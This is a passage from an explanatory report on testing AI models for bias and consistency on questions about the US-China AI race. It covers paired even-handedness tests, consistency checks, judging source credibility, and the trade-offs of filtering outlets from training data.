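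Developers test for even-handedness, meaning whether a model treats opposing views alike. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair has one request from each of two opposing political sides, and another model judges whether the two replies are equally detailed, engaged and willing to help. Scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically loaded. It checks for several kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own.

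Both tests were built mainly around American politics, but the paired method would also work for the race frame. A tester could request one essay arguing that the United States is in an AI race it must win, and another arguing that the race framing is mistaken. If the model wrote the first confidently and filled the second with caveats, it would favor the race frame, regardless of how it answered direct questions.

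Even-handedness has limits as a goal. A model could write two equally persuasive essays that both contain invented figures and still get a perfect score for even-handedness. The people who write the pairs also decide which positions count as opposites. Pairing "America must win the race" with "China must win the race" would test for national bias, but both positions assume there is a race to win. Equal treatment is also wrong for questions with a factual answer, such as whether China has more AI computing power than the United States.

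### Consistency checks

Consistency checks need neither an outcome nor an agreed answer. Researchers change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the model's answer moves. For the question about China, they could run these:

| What changes | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ask how far China is behind, how far the United States is ahead, and how far the United States is behind | The estimate changes, or the model accepts a false premise |
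| Countries | Give two models' scores, then swap the countries attached to them | A gap is "narrow" when one country leads and "commanding" when the other does |
| Language | Ask in English, Chinese and a language with little web text | The estimate or the race vocabulary changes |
| Retrieval | Ask with and without web search | Old figures appear as current ones, or one weak page outweighs several good ones |
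| Date | Ask for the chance that China takes the lead by 2027, then by 2028 | The later date gets the lower probability |

The last check catches a logical error, since anything that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2028. The other checks need a margin for noise, because models' probability estimates can vary by about 10 percentage points when researchers repeat the same prompt. A difference of five points between English and Chinese answers could easily be chance.

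Swapping countries needs the most care, because a country's name can be real evidence. A model that rates China as less likely to catch up because the country has fewer advanced chips is using relevant information. To test for bias, researchers should give the model the facts about chips, money and scores for both sides and ask it only to describe the gap. The countries' names should then have very little effect on the answer.

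The retrieval check is especially useful for questions whose answers change every month. Without a search, a model has no information about releases after its training data ends, so it should give the date of its latest information and a wider range. If a search then turns up newer figures, the estimate should change, so a difference between the two answers isn't necessarily a fault. Researchers would need to check whether the new answer follows the more credible pages.

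These consistency checks are best at finding answers that depend more on the prompt than on the evidence. Passing all of them wouldn't make a model right. A model that answered "two years" every time, in every language, would be consistent but far from every published estimate.

### Credible sources and correct claims

NIST's eight-month estimate already appears on what looks like a content farm. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Trails US AI by 8 Months*, an article on a site with a betting-themed address, gives the figure correctly, and a site with a casino-themed address carries the same text under the same title. Rejecting everything from such sites would mean rejecting a correct figure, but a model that treated the two pages as separate evidence would count one evaluation twice.

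The article also quotes someone it calls CAISI's director, who names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 as frontier American systems. The quotation looks unreliable because Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, two months before the evaluation. The accurate figure makes the doubtful quotation easier to believe. A model would do best to judge each of the article's claims separately, tracing the figure to NIST and leaving out the quotation unless it could find that elsewhere too.

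Sources with a good track record and no reason to distort the answer can still mislead on a particular subject, so how much to trust a source also depends on whether it could know the answer. Superforecasters have an excellent record and nothing to sell, yet in Todd's comparison company leaders, who profit from excitement about AI, predicted its speed more accurately. Those leaders probably know more about what their own laboratories are building, but that knowledge doesn't extend to the Chinese government's plans, as Altman's claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" suggests.

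NIST's estimate deserves the same scrutiny. It comes from the government of one of the two competitors, and American officials have used the lead in negotiations. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and the British and independent estimates aren't very far from it. But if a model treated the estimate as authoritative because of its .gov address, its answers would leave out the disagreement about the size of the gap.

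Even without propaganda, ordinary incentives favor simple claims. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the story that China is certain to catch up spreads more widely because it is simpler than the reality. A claim's popularity is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on this subject.

### What filtering would remove

Developers could remove unreliable outlets from training data and search results altogether. Whether this helps depends mostly on the claims that appear only in those outlets. Suppose the outlets publish 1,000 different claims about AI competition, of which 250 are false, 700 are true and also appear in reliable outlets, and 50 are true and appear nowhere else. Filtering would remove the 250 false claims, and the 700 shared ones would still be available from reliable outlets, but the other 50 would be lost. These numbers are invented, and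 nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why an outlet's overall accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to remove it. Removing an outlet that only copies others would lose almost no unique information, while removing one with its own reporters or documents may lose a lot.

Chinese company and state sources often belong to the second kind. Cottier and Bye based their estimate of Horinger's capacity partly on Huawei's own disclosures about its chips. Huawei has an obvious interest in how its chips are perceived, but a developer who blocked its pages would lose evidence for an estimate that puts China far behind. Blocking state media would remove much of the record of what China's government says it wants from AI, and leave models to rely on descriptions from China's rivals.

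Filtering can also remove minority views that turn out to be right, because a filter meant to select accurate forecasts would in practice select those that agree with the consensus. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress on major open mathematics problems. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A filter that compared claims with expert opinion would have favored Marcus's view, since the median researcher didn't expect such progress until the 2050s.

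The case for filtering is strongest for sites that mass-produce copied text, because they add repetition and very little information. The case is much weaker for partisan outlets, companies and state media, which publish things that a good answer might need. Developers could keep those pages and label their source, or add more reliable pages on the same subject. When a chatbot uses search, developers could also require it to find the original source of any figure before repeating it, which would have led it from the casino site to NIST.
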